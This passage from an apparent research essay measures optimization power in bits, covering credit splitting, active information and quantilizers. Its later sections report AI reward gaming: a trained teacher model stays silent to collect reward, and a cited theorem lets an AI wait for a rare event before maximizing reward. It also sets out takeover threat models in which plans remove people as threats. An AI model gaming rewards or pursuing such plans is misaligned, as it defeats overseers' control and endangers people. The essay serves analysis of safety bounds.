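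The humans and the model also have to work under the same conditions. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from an older model, Claude Opus 5.0, and its efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The experts had seen their scores as they worked, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with people who hadn't seen theirs.

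A human reference can also leave an AI with almost no credit. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature up to 2025, then compared the proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the researchers' broad directions but fell far behind in concrete approaches. If 90 percent of people would do at least as well as an AI, its result scores 0.15 bits, below the 1.44 bits that a random draw scores on average. However, the benchmark ranks proposals by their resemblance to later human work, so a good idea that no researcher pursued in 2026 counts as a failure.

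### Results that no person has matched

If nobody in the population could match the AI, the human probability is zero and the score is infinite. A record of failures can't establish that the probability is zero. A thousand independent failed attempts at a problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis before 2026, would show only that a solution scores at least 8.4 bits. A thousand real attempts provide less evidence because they aren't independent, since mathematicians learn the same methods from the same books.

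A longer time limit can make the score finite. Perhaps nobody could solve a problem in an afternoon, but someone might well solve it within ten years. We can estimate that chance from how often people solve comparable problems. If they solve 1 percent of comparable open problems each year, a solution scores 6.6 bits against one year of human work and 3.4 bits against ten. The difficulty is deciding which problems are comparable.

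Jaffe and Sherburn had a related problem with models that passed the best expert's final score. Comparing such a model directly with the experts measures how quickly it reached that score but not how far it went beyond it. They therefore compared the newest models with Claude Opus 5.0 and converted the results to the human scale, using models they could compare with both the experts and Opus 5.0.

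The same approach is possible with bits. Suppose that one expert in 8 matches an older model's typical result, and that the older model matches a newer model's result once in 16 runs. The first step is worth 3 bits and the second 4, so the newer model's result gets 7 bits relative to the experts. The sum is correct only if experts who match the older model's typical result are as likely as the older model to match the newer model's result. We can't check this if no expert has matched the newer model's result.

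A network that imitates people, like AlphaGo's, avoids infinite scores by giving every legal move some probability. But for a move that no person has ever played in a similar position, the probability depends entirely on how the network generalizes from other moves.

### When people learn from the AI

According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, players of all levels have examined moves 37 and 78 ever since, and AlphaGo inspired players around the world to find new approaches. If strong players would now play move 37 once in 100 times, its surprisal would be 6.6 bits instead of 13.3. The reference distribution therefore also needs a date, such as "strong online players before March 2016", so that later learning doesn't change the score.

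Once the AI's solution is public, anyone who knows of it can copy it, so the number of bits credited relative to those people falls to nearly zero. The reference distribution therefore has to describe what people could produce before they saw the answer. Asking experts afterward whether they would have found it is a poor substitute, because a solution can seem obvious to someone who has just read it.

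Banning AI during the test doesn't recreate the earlier population, because experts who worked without an AI adviser in 2026 may already have learned from AI in their jobs. People without that experience will become harder to find. Old records, such as Go games from before 2016, show what people did at the time. Old records of reports, proofs and programs seldom include how long each person worked or how many attempts failed, so they give only a rough estimate of the probability.

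## Dividing the total among training, search and human choice

When a trained model, a search and a person all contribute to an answer, each can raise the probability of success, and the total number of bits splits into one term for each of them. Let T be the target region, U the uniform distribution over strings and M the model prior. Then

log₂ 1/U(T) = log₂ M(T)/U(T) + log₂ 1/M(T).

The left side is the optimization power of reaching T, measured from the uniform distribution. The right side splits it into log₂ M(T)/U(T), the part due to training, and log₂ 1/M(T), the part left for search and human choice. M(T) cancels, so the equation holds for any two distributions that give T a positive probability. Using M instead of U as the reference removes the training term and leaves the other unchanged.

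Suppose U(T) is 2^−300 and M(T) is 2^−12, or about 1 in 4,000. A search improves the model's drafts until each proposal has a 1 in 8 chance of being acceptable. A person then looks at eight independent proposals and picks an acceptable one if there is one. All eight fail with probability (7/8)⁸ = 0.344, so the person succeeds with probability 0.656. Training is credited with 300 − 12 = 288 bits, search with 12 − 3 = 9, and the person with log₂(0.656/0.125) = 2.39. The remaining 0.61 bits are not credited to any of the three, because about a third of the attempts fail.

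The table shows how the person's share depends on the reference distribution. The last two rows use a human reference, the chance that the person would have succeeded without the AI:

| Reference distribution | Chance of success under it | AI's bits | Person's bits | Person's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over strings | 2^−300 | 297 | 2.39 | 0.8% |
| Model prior | 2^−12 | 9 | 2.39 | 21% |
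| Unaided person, hard task | 2^−5 | 2 | 2.39 | 54% |
| Unaided person, easy task | 1/2 | −2 | 2.39 | none |

The person's 2.39 bits are the same in every row because they are calculated from the chances of success with and without the person's choice, and neither chance depends on the reference. Only the AI's figure changes, so the person's share of the total for the same work can be under 1 percent or more than half, depending on the reference. Whether a share of the bits is also a share of the control over the result is a separate question.

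In the last row, a single AI proposal is worse than what the person would produce alone, so the AI's figure is negative. The AI is still useful, because choosing among eight proposals raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.656, a total gain of 0.39 bits. But shares only make sense when none of the terms is negative. Here, dividing the person's 2.39 bits by the total of 0.39 would give the person a share of about 600 percent.

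### Active information

William Dembski, a mathematician and philosopher, and the engineer Robert Marks use the term "active information" for log₂(q/p), where p is the chance of success under a uniform distribution and q is the chance with the search. In *Conservation of Information in Search* (2009), they call −log₂ p the problem's "endogenous information", which is the same quantity as biologists' functional information. They call −log₂ q, the difficulty that remains with the search, the "exogenous information". In the example above, these are 300 and 0.61 bits, and the active information is the difference, 299.39 bits.

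Dembski and Marks illustrate the measure with a combination lock that has five wheels of ten digits. Eight different guesses open it with probability 0.00008, so the endogenous information is 13.6 bits. If a hint reveals that all five digits are even, only 3,125 combinations remain, and eight guesses succeed with probability 0.00256, or 8.6 bits. The hint therefore provides 5 bits of active information. A false hint has negative active information because it makes success less likely than guessing at random.

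Making eight guesses instead of one adds another 3 bits, because when success is this rare, eight guesses are about eight times as likely to succeed as one. The person who picks among eight proposals gets only 2.39 bits because success is fairly common there, so sometimes two or more proposals are acceptable and the person needs only one.

Dembski and Marks use the uniform distribution as their baseline but note that others are possible. Their later paper, *The Search for a Search* (Dembski and Marks, 2010), defines active information between any two distributions, so the equation can include more stages. For example, if T is a single text of 63 lowercase letters and spaces, U(T) is about 2^−300. By Dembski and Marks's figures, knowing how often each letter occurs in English saves 0.71 bits per character, or about 45 bits for a typical text of this length. A table of 27 letter frequencies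 would then account for 45 of training's 288 bits, and everything else the model learned would account for the other 243.

### The argument for a designer

Dembski and Marks developed active information as part of the case for intelligent design, the claim that living things show signs of an intelligent cause. In *New Peer-Reviewed Pro-ID Article in Mainstream Math/Eng Literature*, Dembski (2009) presented their first paper as support for that claim. In a reply quoted in the blog post *william dembski curiouser and curiouser* (2009), he wrote that the information requirements of evolution point to sources beyond evolution and so, indirectly, to a designer. He was still applying the idea to the origin of life in January 2026, according to the podcast episode *Applying Information Conservation to Biological Origins* (ID the Future, 2026).

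The argument starts from the fact that evolution finds working organisms far more often than uniform sampling would, so it has a great deal of active information. Dembski and Marks hold that a search cannot create this information, only use what something else supplies. In a computer simulation the programmer supplies it, and Dembski concludes that a designer supplied it for life.

A standard test case is a program by the biologist Richard Dawkins that evolves random letters into a 28-character line from *Hamlet*. Random typing would need about 27²⁸, or 10⁴⁰, tries. *A peer-reviewed article that supports ID . . . or something else* (The Panda's Thumb, 2009), a post on a blog critical of intelligent design, says that one version of the program needs about 728 tries and so has about 124 bits of active information. The post interprets Dembski and Marks as saying that those bits are already present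 in the fitness surface (how fitness changes between neighboring genotypes) and that natural selection only transfers them into the genotype.

The same question arises for the 9 bits credited to search in the example. The search needs an evaluator to select which drafts to improve, so the person who wrote the evaluator could claim some of those bits. The equation divides bits among stages of the process but doesn't identify who or what made a stage effective.

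### Häggström's criticism

In *Intelligent Design and the NFL Theorems* (2005), the mathematician Olle Häggström examined an earlier form of the argument, from Dembski's 2002 book *No Free Lunch*. The book relies on a theorem by David Wolpert and William Macready. If one averages over every possible way of assigning fitness values to the candidates, all searches that never test a candidate twice are equally likely to reach the target within a given number of steps, so none is better than blind search.

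Häggström points out that averaging over all assignments is the same as drawing each candidate's fitness independently at random. Testing one candidate then gives no information about any other. He compares this to looking for the ace of spades in a shuffled deck spread face down, where no order of turning over the cards is better than another. Real fitness values are not independent, because similar genomes usually have similar fitness. If they didn't, changing a single letter of a person's DNA would be as harmful as assembling a new genome at random.

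Häggström uses a thought experiment to dispute the claim that averaging over all possibilities is impartial. Suppose a biologist tests 1,000 pairs of neighboring genomes and finds nearly equal fitness within each pair but large differences between pairs. That would be strong evidence that neighbors generally have similar fitness. But under the uniform assumption, fitness values are independent, so the biologist should still expect the next pair to differ as much as any two random genomes. The biologist could therefore not learn the pattern from any amount of data.

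According to Häggström, Dembski claims in the second branch of his argument that if real fitness values are not uniformly random, a designer must have arranged them. Häggström replies that there is no reason to expect nature to produce a uniform distribution. Such distributions have no privileged status and rarely describe physical or biological systems well. Similar genomes have similar fitness because similar causes tend to have similar effects, which ordinary science can explain. When Dembski and Marks defended the argument, Häggström wrote a further reply, listed in The Panda's Thumb's *Häggström* (2007) as "Uniform distribution is a model assumption".

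This criticism doesn't affect the equation for dividing bits, which is only arithmetic. M(T) is 2^288 times as large as U(T) whether or not any real process draws strings uniformly. Inferring a designer also requires assuming that nature without a designer would follow the uniform distribution, and that only an intelligence could produce a departure from it. Salt crystals are a counterexample to both assumptions. Their atoms form a regular grid that would be extremely improbable if each atom's position were uniformly random, but the forces between the atoms are enough to explain it. People did design the language model's training, but we know this from the model's history, not from the 288 bits.

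Two critics made the same distinction in a later exchange about a paper by Dembski, Winston Ewert and Marks. In *Why ID Advocates Downplay Our Disagreement With Them* (The Panda's Thumb, 2015), they accept the theorems but dispute the conclusions drawn from them. In their simple model, organisms that reproduce and differ in fitness reach higher fitness far more effectively than random guessing does.

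Dembski and Marks also treat finding a good search as a search among all possible probability distributions over the candidates, and prove that it is at least as hard as the original problem. But they measure difficulty by a uniform draw from those distributions, so Häggström's objection applies again, since nobody finds a language model by drawing distributions at random.

### Later statistical work

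Díaz-Pachón and Hössjer turn active information into a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that an outcome comes from a reference distribution P₀, and the alternative is that it comes from another distribution P. If we observe only that the outcome lies in the target region T, the log-likelihood ratio equals the active information. In the example, an acceptable answer favors the model prior over the uniform distribution by a factor of 2^288. This is overwhelming evidence against uniform sampling, but any other process that often reaches T would also pass the test.

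They also allow reference distributions other than the uniform one. When outcomes have no upper limit, a uniform distribution doesn't exist, so they use the distribution with the highest entropy that satisfies given constraints, such as a known average. Another option is the long-run distribution of a process that models the system without outside information. This option largely meets Häggström's objection, because anyone who uses it has to justify it as a description of how outcomes arise. The model prior describes how an AI's answers arise.

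In one family of searches they study, a parameter θ sets the strength of the search. The search multiplies the probability of each outcome x by e^(θf(x)), where f(x) is the outcome's quality, and rescales the results to sum to 1. As θ increases from 0, the active information rises from zero toward a maximum of log₂(1/P₀(T)). If f is 1 for acceptable answers and 0 for all others, raising the chance of success from 2^−12 to 1/8 requires multiplying the weight of each acceptable answer by 585.

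In *The Famine of Forte*, Montañez (2016) keeps uniform sampling as the baseline because it is simple and always available. He proves that any given algorithm can do much better than uniform sampling on only a small fraction of possible problems. For a language model, the average of M(T) over all target regions the same size as T equals U(T), because every string belongs to the same number of these regions. At most one region in 2^288 can therefore have a probability of 2^−12 or more under the model, since otherwise the average would exceed U(T).

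The bound holds whatever distribution real problems follow, but it counts *possible* problems. Most of these are arbitrary collections of gibberish that no one would ever ask for, and all the tasks that people actually give to a language model could lie within the favorable fraction. Montañez's other main bound includes the distribution of problems explicitly:

q ≤ [I(T; F) + D + 1] / I_Ω.

Here q is the average chance of success per candidate tested, and I_Ω is the endogenous information. I(T; F) is the information that the search's data and feedback carry about the target, and D is the KL divergence of the distribution of targets from the uniform distribution. If every problem has 300 bits of endogenous information, an average success rate of 1/8 requires I(T; F) + D to be at least 36.5 bits. Some of these bits may come from D, which is large when real targets are concentrated in a small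 part of the space.

Montañez's success rate averages over all the candidates that a search tests, including the poor early ones. *Decomposable Probability-of-Success Metrics in Algorithmic Search* (Sam, Williams and colleagues, 2020) extends the results to other measures, including the chance of success at the last step, which is the relevant measure for a person who sees only finished proposals.

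Training that makes some answers more likely has to make others less likely. If a search over eight equally likely outcomes doubles the target's probability from 1/8 to 1/4, the target's active information is 1 bit. If the other seven outcomes share the loss equally, each has an active information of −0.22 bits, and the average over all eight is −0.07 bits. Dembski and Marks prove that this average, weighted by the reference distribution, is never positive, because it is the negative of a KL divergence. Chen and Díaz-Pachón (2025), in *Conserved active information*, propose a symmetric version that counts net gains and losses over the whole space and distinguishes cases that the KL divergence does not.

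### Credit depends on the order

The person's 2.39 bits depend on the order in which one counts the contributions, but not on the reference distribution. Suppose the person first picks among eight raw outputs of the model, without any search. The chance of success rises from 2^−12 to almost exactly 2^−9, so the person gets 3.00 bits. Adding search then raises the chance to 0.656, which gives search 8.39 bits instead of 9. The total is still 11.39 bits, but the person's share rises from 21 to 26 percent.

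Neither order is more correct. The Shapley value, a common compromise in game theory, averages each contributor's credit over all orders. With training fixed as the first stage, it is 2.70 bits for the person and 8.70 bits for search.

Here the order makes little difference, but it can determine which one gets all the credit when contributions overlap or depend on each other. Suppose one hint about the lock is that all digits are even and another is that none is odd. Whichever comes first gets 5 bits and the other gets none. Or suppose one note gives the combination with a secret random number added, and another gives the secret number. Either note is useless alone, so the one that comes second gets all 16.6 bits. A person's idea and an AI's ability to carry it out may depend on each other in the same way.

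Adding a stage can reduce the total. Dembski and Marks describe a search for a 36-character phrase that first looks for two shorter phrases, to learn which letters to use and how often. The search has 29 bits of active information, but skipping the second short phrase raises this to 50, so that stage contributes −21 bits.

### Divergences and repeated selection

The simple sum works because every term refers to the same target region. KL divergences describe whole distributions, and for three distributions R, Q and P they satisfy

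D(P‖R) = D(P‖Q) + D(Q‖R) + Σ [P(x) − Q(x)] log₂ [Q(x)/R(x)],

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. The last term, the cross term, can be positive or negative. It is zero if Q only rules out some outcomes of a uniform R, leaves the rest equally likely, and P stays within them.

Best-of-n sampling usually has a positive cross term. Suppose a search draws eight batches of 64 outputs and keeps the best of each, and a person then picks the best of the eight winners by the same ranking. The result is the best of all 512 outputs. By the formula for best-of-n, the search's selection has a divergence of 4.58 bits and the person's has a divergence of 1.74 bits, for a total of 6.32. The divergence of best-of-512 is 7.56 bits, so the cross term is the remaining 1.24 bits.

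The cross term can be negative when the second step undoes the first. Suppose R is thirty flips of a fair coin, Q is thirty flips of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time, and P is thirty flips of a coin that lands tails 75% of the time. Q and P are each 5.7 bits from R, but P is 23.8 bits from Q, so the cross term is −23.8 bits. If training moved a model in one direction and search moved its outputs back, adding the two divergences would greatly overstate the distance from the starting point.

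The best of eight winners from batches of 64 may not be the best of all 512 outputs if the person and the search rank outputs differently. Suppose the search uses an automatic score that is unrelated to the person's taste. Each winner is then a random draw by the person's ranking, so the final choice is only the best of eight random outputs. The chance that it lies in the top 1/512 of the model's outputs is 1.6 percent, compared with 63 percent if the two rankings agree, a loss of 5.3 bits.

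The proposals also have to be independent for the person to get 2.39 bits. If the search shows eight near-copies of one draft, they all succeed or all fail, and choosing among them adds no bits. If exactly one of the eight is always acceptable, the person always succeeds and gets the full 3 bits. Each proposal has a 1 in 8 chance of success in both cases, so we can't tell the cases apart by testing single proposals.

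### The prompt and the human share

The model prior depends on the prompt, so the 288 bits credited to training include whatever the prompt contributed. If the unprompted model would produce an acceptable answer with probability 2^−40, training gets 260 of those bits and the prompt gets 28. With the unprompted model as the reference, the person who wrote the prompt and chose the answer gets 30.39 of 39.39 bits, or 77 percent.

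Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, propose a ratio of this kind for text. If x is the person's input and y the resulting text, the human contribution is

φ = [I(y) − I(y | x)] / I(y),

where I(y) is the surprisal of the exact text under the model without the input, and I(y | x) is its surprisal with the input. The numerator is the active information of the prompt when the target region contains only the text y.

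To test the ratio, the researchers had language models write news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents. The input was a full text to polish, a summary, a title or, except for poems, a subject of a few words. In each domain, the ratio generally fell as the input became less informative. The ratio also gave plausible results on real conversations with ChatGPT, such as a human contribution of 92.86 percent for one editing request and 16.14 percent for one creative writing request.

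Three annotators then compared 1,500 pairs of texts and judged which text in each pair had the higher human contribution. Their majority verdict agreed with the ratio for 95.93 percent of the pairs. However, the pairs excluded close cases, with a difference of 0.1 or less, and the annotators were instructed to judge the share of information that came from the human input. The result shows that people can apply this definition consistently, but not that they would have chosen it themselves.

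The denominator is the surprisal of one exact text, so the ratio also depends on details that don't matter. If a title saves 40 bits on a text with a surprisal of 200 bits, the human contribution is 20 percent. If the same title produces a longer text with a surprisal of 400 bits and still saves only 40, the contribution is 10 percent. Xie and colleagues found that the ratio fell when they asked for longer texts, and that a higher sampling temperature generally lowers it too. They expected both results, since they define the contribution as a share of the output's information. But some of the remaining information, I(y | x), comes from random choices between equally good words, which the ratio effectively credits to the AI.

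The ratio does not count selection, since a person who picks one of eight texts adds nothing to x. Even if it did, the full 3 bits of that choice would be only 0.6 percent of a text with a surprisal of 500 bits, compared with the 21 percent that the person gets in the running example with the model prior as the reference. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that selecting and compiling AI text may be a significant creative contribution. But someone who pastes in a text from elsewhere and asks the model to repeat it gets nearly 100 percent.

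When the input is unknown, the method estimates the smallest human contribution that could plausibly have led to the text. It assumes that, with a suitable input, the text would have an average surprisal of at most 0.55 nats per token under Llama-3, and it credits any surprisal above that to a person. The estimates agreed with the annotators on 92.87 percent of the same pairs. But the method also credits a person with randomness that came from a computer. Tokens drawn uniformly from a list of 100,000 have an average surprisal of at least 11.5 nats under any model, so a page of computer-generated gibberish would get a human contribution of at least 95 percent.

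## Distance from a trusted policy as a bound on risk

Counting bits can also limit how much harm an AI's choices may do, but only if the reference distribution is a *trusted policy*, a way of acting whose expected harm people already know to be acceptable. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a selection method with such a guarantee, called a *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes the method. A quantilizer ranks the trusted policy's possible actions by expected usefulness, then draws at random from the top fraction q, keeping the relative probabilities of the actions within it.

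MIRI gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash. If it always picked the most profitable strategy, it might crash the market. A quantilizer could instead start from the strategies that experienced traders use and pick one at random from the most profitable tenth.

Let D(a) be the trusted policy's probability of taking action a, Q(a) the quantilizer's, and c(a) the action's cost, which is never negative. Restricting the choice to the top fraction q multiplies no action's probability by more than 1/q, so

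Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q for every action a, and therefore

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a) c(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times the trusted policy's. If q is 2^−b, every action the quantilizer can pick has an optimization power of at least b bits, and the expected cost rises by a factor of at most 2^b. The proof doesn't depend on which actions are costly, so it also covers harms nobody has thought of.

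Suppose traders who follow the trusted policy have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a crash. After 10 bits of selection, the chance is at most 1,024 in a million, or about one in a thousand. It reaches this bound only if all the strategies that cause crashes are among the most profitable thousandth. If profit is unrelated to crashes, the chance stays at one in a million. After 20 bits, the bound exceeds 1 and is useless. Someone who will accept a risk of one in 10,000 can allow up to log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits of selection.

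A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* recommends best-of-n sampling as simpler than quantilization and almost as good. The expected harm from the chosen draft can't exceed the total expected harm from all n drafts, so it is at most n times the expected harm from a single random draft. Likewise, a person who picks one of eight proposals takes at most eight times the risk of picking one at random. But if the proposals come from an AI that nobody has reason to trust, the risk of a random proposal is unknown, so the person can't tell how large eight times that risk is.

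A quantilizer that draws drafts until one is good enough needs about 2^b drafts per action, which is feasible for 10 bits but not for 40. Training a model to act like a quantilizer directly would avoid drawing so many drafts, but how to do so is an open problem, according to a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organization.

### Why the reference has to be trusted

The inequality holds for any reference distribution, but it gives no useful guarantee when the reference is uniform. Someone who turned a car's steering wheel at random would soon crash, so a guarantee of at most 1,000 times that harm is worthless. Random strings of text are mostly harmless gibberish, but finding a good answer among them takes far more bits. If acceptable answers make up 2^−300 of all strings and harmful answers are equally common, the bound after 300 bits of selection is 2^300 × 2^−300 = 1,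 which rules nothing out. To lower the bound to one in a thousand, someone would have to show that harmful strings are a thousand times rarer than acceptable ones. Sampling random strings can't show this, because no practical sample would contain either kind.

A language model's own output is easier to test. If 10,000 samples contain no harmful output, the rate of harm is below 3 in 10,000 with 95 percent confidence, and it stays below 1 percent after 5 bits of selection. After 12 bits, the test no longer guarantees any limit on the rate. The test also covers only harms that the testers can recognize, on the kinds of task they tried.

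The human reference distribution is another candidate, since people have long experience of what competent professionals do and how often it goes wrong. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. A quantilizer that did this would also be unlikely to hand its task to an AI that maximizes without limit, if humans would rarely do so.

### Hidden benefits and repeated decisions

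The proof requires costs that are never negative, so benefits can't be subtracted from harms. Suppose half of the trusted policy's actions do 10 units of unnoticed harm and the other half do 10 units of unnoticed good. The average is zero, but one bit of selection could leave only the harmful half. If only harms are counted, the expected cost is 5 and the bound after one bit of selection is 10, which is correct. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, proves that if both unnoticed harms and unnoticed benefits can be unlimited, only exact imitation of the trusted policy has a guarantee.

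When the guarantee applies, no other method gives a better guarantee for the same usefulness. A policy that makes some action t times as likely could have t times the trusted policy's cost, because all of that cost might come from that one action. This is why a quantilizer chooses at random. *When to use quantilization* notes that many methods instead pick the single action with the best weighted sum of usefulness and log-probability under the reference. If the trusted policy takes that action once in a billion times, always taking it could multiply the cost by a billion.

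Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with a flawed reward, using recordings of human play as the trusted policy. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward when the real aim was to keep moving. An agent trained to maximize the reward leaned forward and fell over. Quantilizers did better than the maximizing agent on all three tasks. One clearly beat plain imitation on the hopping task, with q = 0.01 (6.6 bits), but on the other two tasks quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The quantilizers were networks trained on the best recordings, so they only approximated the distribution in the theorem.

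Bits of selection add up quickly over repeated decisions. Suppose that a harm requires ten particular steps in a row, and that the trusted policy takes each with probability 1/10, given the earlier ones. Its chance of causing the harm is one in 10 billion. Three bits of selection at every step can raise each probability to 0.8, and the chance of all ten to 0.8^10, or 11 percent. The bound still holds, because the ten steps use 30 bits in total, which allows about a billionfold increase. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to sequences of decisions, but it relies on an independence assumption about costs, which could fail when a harm builds up over several steps.

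*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses a trusted policy as a fallback instead. At each step, the method estimates an upper bound on the total cost if the trusted policy took over from there. If this bound would reach a set limit, the trusted policy takes over permanently, which keeps the expected total cost below the limit. Until then, the AI can move any distance from the trusted policy. But someone has to specify the cost and measure it along the way, which a quantilizer doesn't require.

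### Measuring a whole model against a quantilizer

The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger used quantilizers to redefine optimization power for a whole model instead of a single outcome. The model's score is −log₂ q, where q is the smallest fraction at which a quantilizer achieves at least as much expected utility as the model.

Suppose utility is evenly spread between 0 and 1 under the reference distribution. The top fraction q then averages 1 − q/2. A model that averages 0.95 matches a quantilizer with q = 0.1 and scores 3.3 bits. A model that draws from the reference averages 0.5, which matches q = 1, so it scores zero instead of the 1.44 bits that a random draw gets on average under Yudkowsky's definition. The new score depends on how much better one outcome is than another, not just on their ranks. It can also fail to exist. If the best thousandth of outcomes are all equally good, a model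 that always lands there matches every positive q up to 1/1,000, so there is no smallest q.

A model that scores 3.3 bits is as useful as a quantilizer with q = 0.1, but it may be less safe. It might always take one action with a utility of 0.95 that the trusted policy takes once in a million times. The quantilizer would raise expected harm at most tenfold, whereas this model could raise it a millionfold. Hubinger suggests a universal prior as the reference for a very general measure, but nobody has shown that a random program's expected harm is acceptable. Hubinger wanted to check whether an AI is equally good at pursuing different goals, such as making money and improving the world, which doesn't require a trusted reference.

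### A capped ratio and a small average

Developers who train language models by reinforcement learning commonly limit the KL divergence from the original model. This constraint is much weaker than a quantilizer's, which caps the likelihood ratio Q(a)/D(a) at 2^b for *every* action. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio over the new policy's actions, so a huge ratio hardly affects it if the new policy seldom takes the action.

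Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, approximate the divergence from the reference of a policy that copies it except for taking one rare action a fraction α of the time. If the reference takes this action with a much smaller probability p, the divergence is about α log₂(α/p) bits. With p at one in a million and α at 1 percent, the approximation gives 0.13 bits, and the exact figure is 0.12. The action has become 10,000 times as likely, whereas a cap of 0.12 bits on the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities would allow an increase of at most 9 percent.

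The table shows the highest chance of harm that each kind of limit permits when the trusted policy's chance of harm, p, is one in a million. For a KL limit of d bits, that highest chance is the α that solves α log₂(α/p) + (1 − α) log₂((1 − α)/(1 − p)) = d.

| Limit | Capped likelihood ratio | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bits | 1.07 in a million | 0.9% |
| 1 bit | 2 in a million | 6.8% |
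| 5 bits | 32 in a million | 29% |
| 10 bits | 0.1% | 55% |

Kwa and colleagues prove a stronger result about rewards. If the reward under the reference distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are not very rare, some policy achieves an arbitrarily high average reward with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Taking an action with reward t with probability c/t adds about c to the average, and the divergence this requires shrinks toward zero as t grows. If the extreme rewards are errors in the reward model, the policy may be no more useful than the reference policy.

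The reward models they tested seemed light-tailed, so this failure may be uncommon now. The highest-reward text they could find for one model had a surprisal of about 1,900 bits under the language model. Producing it 1 percent of the time would add 19 bits of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. But light-tailed rewards don't prevent the case in the table, where a policy on rare occasions does something very harmful.

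### Staying close to an imitation

A trusted person's exact probabilities are unknown, so developers use a model that imitates the person. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that an AI can stay close to the imitator and still move far from the person. Suppose the person never takes some action and the imitator gives it a probability of one in 1,000. The imitator is still an excellent predictor, since the person's KL divergence from it is only 0.0014 bits. An AI that copies the imitator exactly has a divergence of zero from it but an infinite one from the person. If the AI may also apply 10 bits of selection, it can take the action every time, even under a cap on the probability ratio, because 10 bits allows a 1,024-fold increase.

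Cohen and colleagues study an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about the person and gives shorter programs more weight. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some unprecedented event E, then predicts that the person will maximize the AI's reward. The second program is Δ bits longer, enough to describe the event, the reward and a search for good actions. Past data can't favor either one, because their predictions have been identical. The imitator therefore gives reward-maximizing behavior after E at least 2^−Δ of the probability. An AI with a budget of Δ bits can wait for E and then maximize its reward, even if the person would never do so. Capping the ratio at Δ bits would not stop it, because the argument bounds the ratio itself.

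More training data helps very little. As the data grows, the simplest event not yet in it takes more bits to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of bits grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

The researchers also ran an experiment in which two copies of Mixtral, an open-weight language model, continued a conversation between a teacher and a student. The original model wrote the student's lines. A copy trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's, and earned more reward the more positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers limited the trained copy's total KL divergence from the original to 10 or 20 nats (14 or 29 bits) per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. Most of the divergence came from the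 first few empty replies, because after those the original model also predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the teacher stayed silent less reliably. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original model's to those of the 10-nat version 85 percent of the time.

Ten nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 conversations in the training data has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher was further from human behavior than from the model that imitates it. The experiment supports the claim that imitators allow simple behavior that people would not show. It doesn't test the claim that the best ways of earning reward are simple, and a silent teacher is much less serious than the catastrophes the theorem concerns.

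The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis gives it. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the AI asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true description of the person is among the plausible hypotheses, the imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to take an action. Capping the AI's action probabilities at 2^b times the imitator's then also caps them at 2^b times the person's, which restores the quantilizer's guarantee. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator in practice.

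### Random plans that succeed

Some arguments about AI risk use a reference distribution to predict harm instead of limiting it. In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, Rob Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random from all the plans that could be written down, weighted by length. All we know about the plan is that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal, such as inventing software that runs a simulated human brain at high speed. Bensinger argues that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. A plan for such a hard goal usually involves acquiring powerful capabilities, and it is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and removes threats. People are a possible threat, and they need resources that the plan could use. Bensinger also cites Nate Soares, another MIRI researcher, who argues that there are many bad outcomes for every good one.

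Keeping only the successful plans is quantilizing with q equal to the probability of success. The share of lethal plans among them is therefore at most the probability of a lethal plan divided by the probability of a successful one. If a careful human organization's plans would achieve the goal once in 1,000 attempts and kill everyone once in a billion, at most one in a million of its successful plans would be lethal. If a length-weighted random plan instead succeeds with probability 2^−1,000 and is lethal with probability 2^−990, the bound is 1,024, so all of the successful plans could be lethal, or none of them.

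The claim that *most* successful plans are lethal depends on the reference distribution, unlike the claim that resources help with almost any ambitious goal, which is about the world. A commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* doubts that most successful plans are lethal even when plans are weighted by length, because a plan that includes taking over the world may be longer than one that doesn't. If including it adds 20 bits to a plan, the plan has about a millionth of the weight, and lethal plans would have to be about a million times as numerous as the others to be equally probable overall.

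The argument also depends on a premise about where an AI's plans come from. Bensinger holds that current methods are on track to produce systems whose plans are more like random ones than like those of a civilization of brilliant humans, though he concedes that neither is a good approximation. The AI researcher Quintin Pope objected that any method of generating plans amounts to random sampling from *some* distribution. To predict disaster, one has to say what the AI's distribution is and how it differs from the human one.

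In reply, another commenter suggested restating the argument to say that human plans have special features that come from human biology and culture, and that large neural networks will lack these features, so their plans will differ from ours far more than any two people's plans differ. Pope expects training on human text to make the networks more human-like. Bensinger answers that a system can predict people without resembling them, just as it can model clouds without being a cloud. How far each of them is right depends on the particular trained model and can't be determined from the length-weighted distribution.

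### Counting the ways to go wrong

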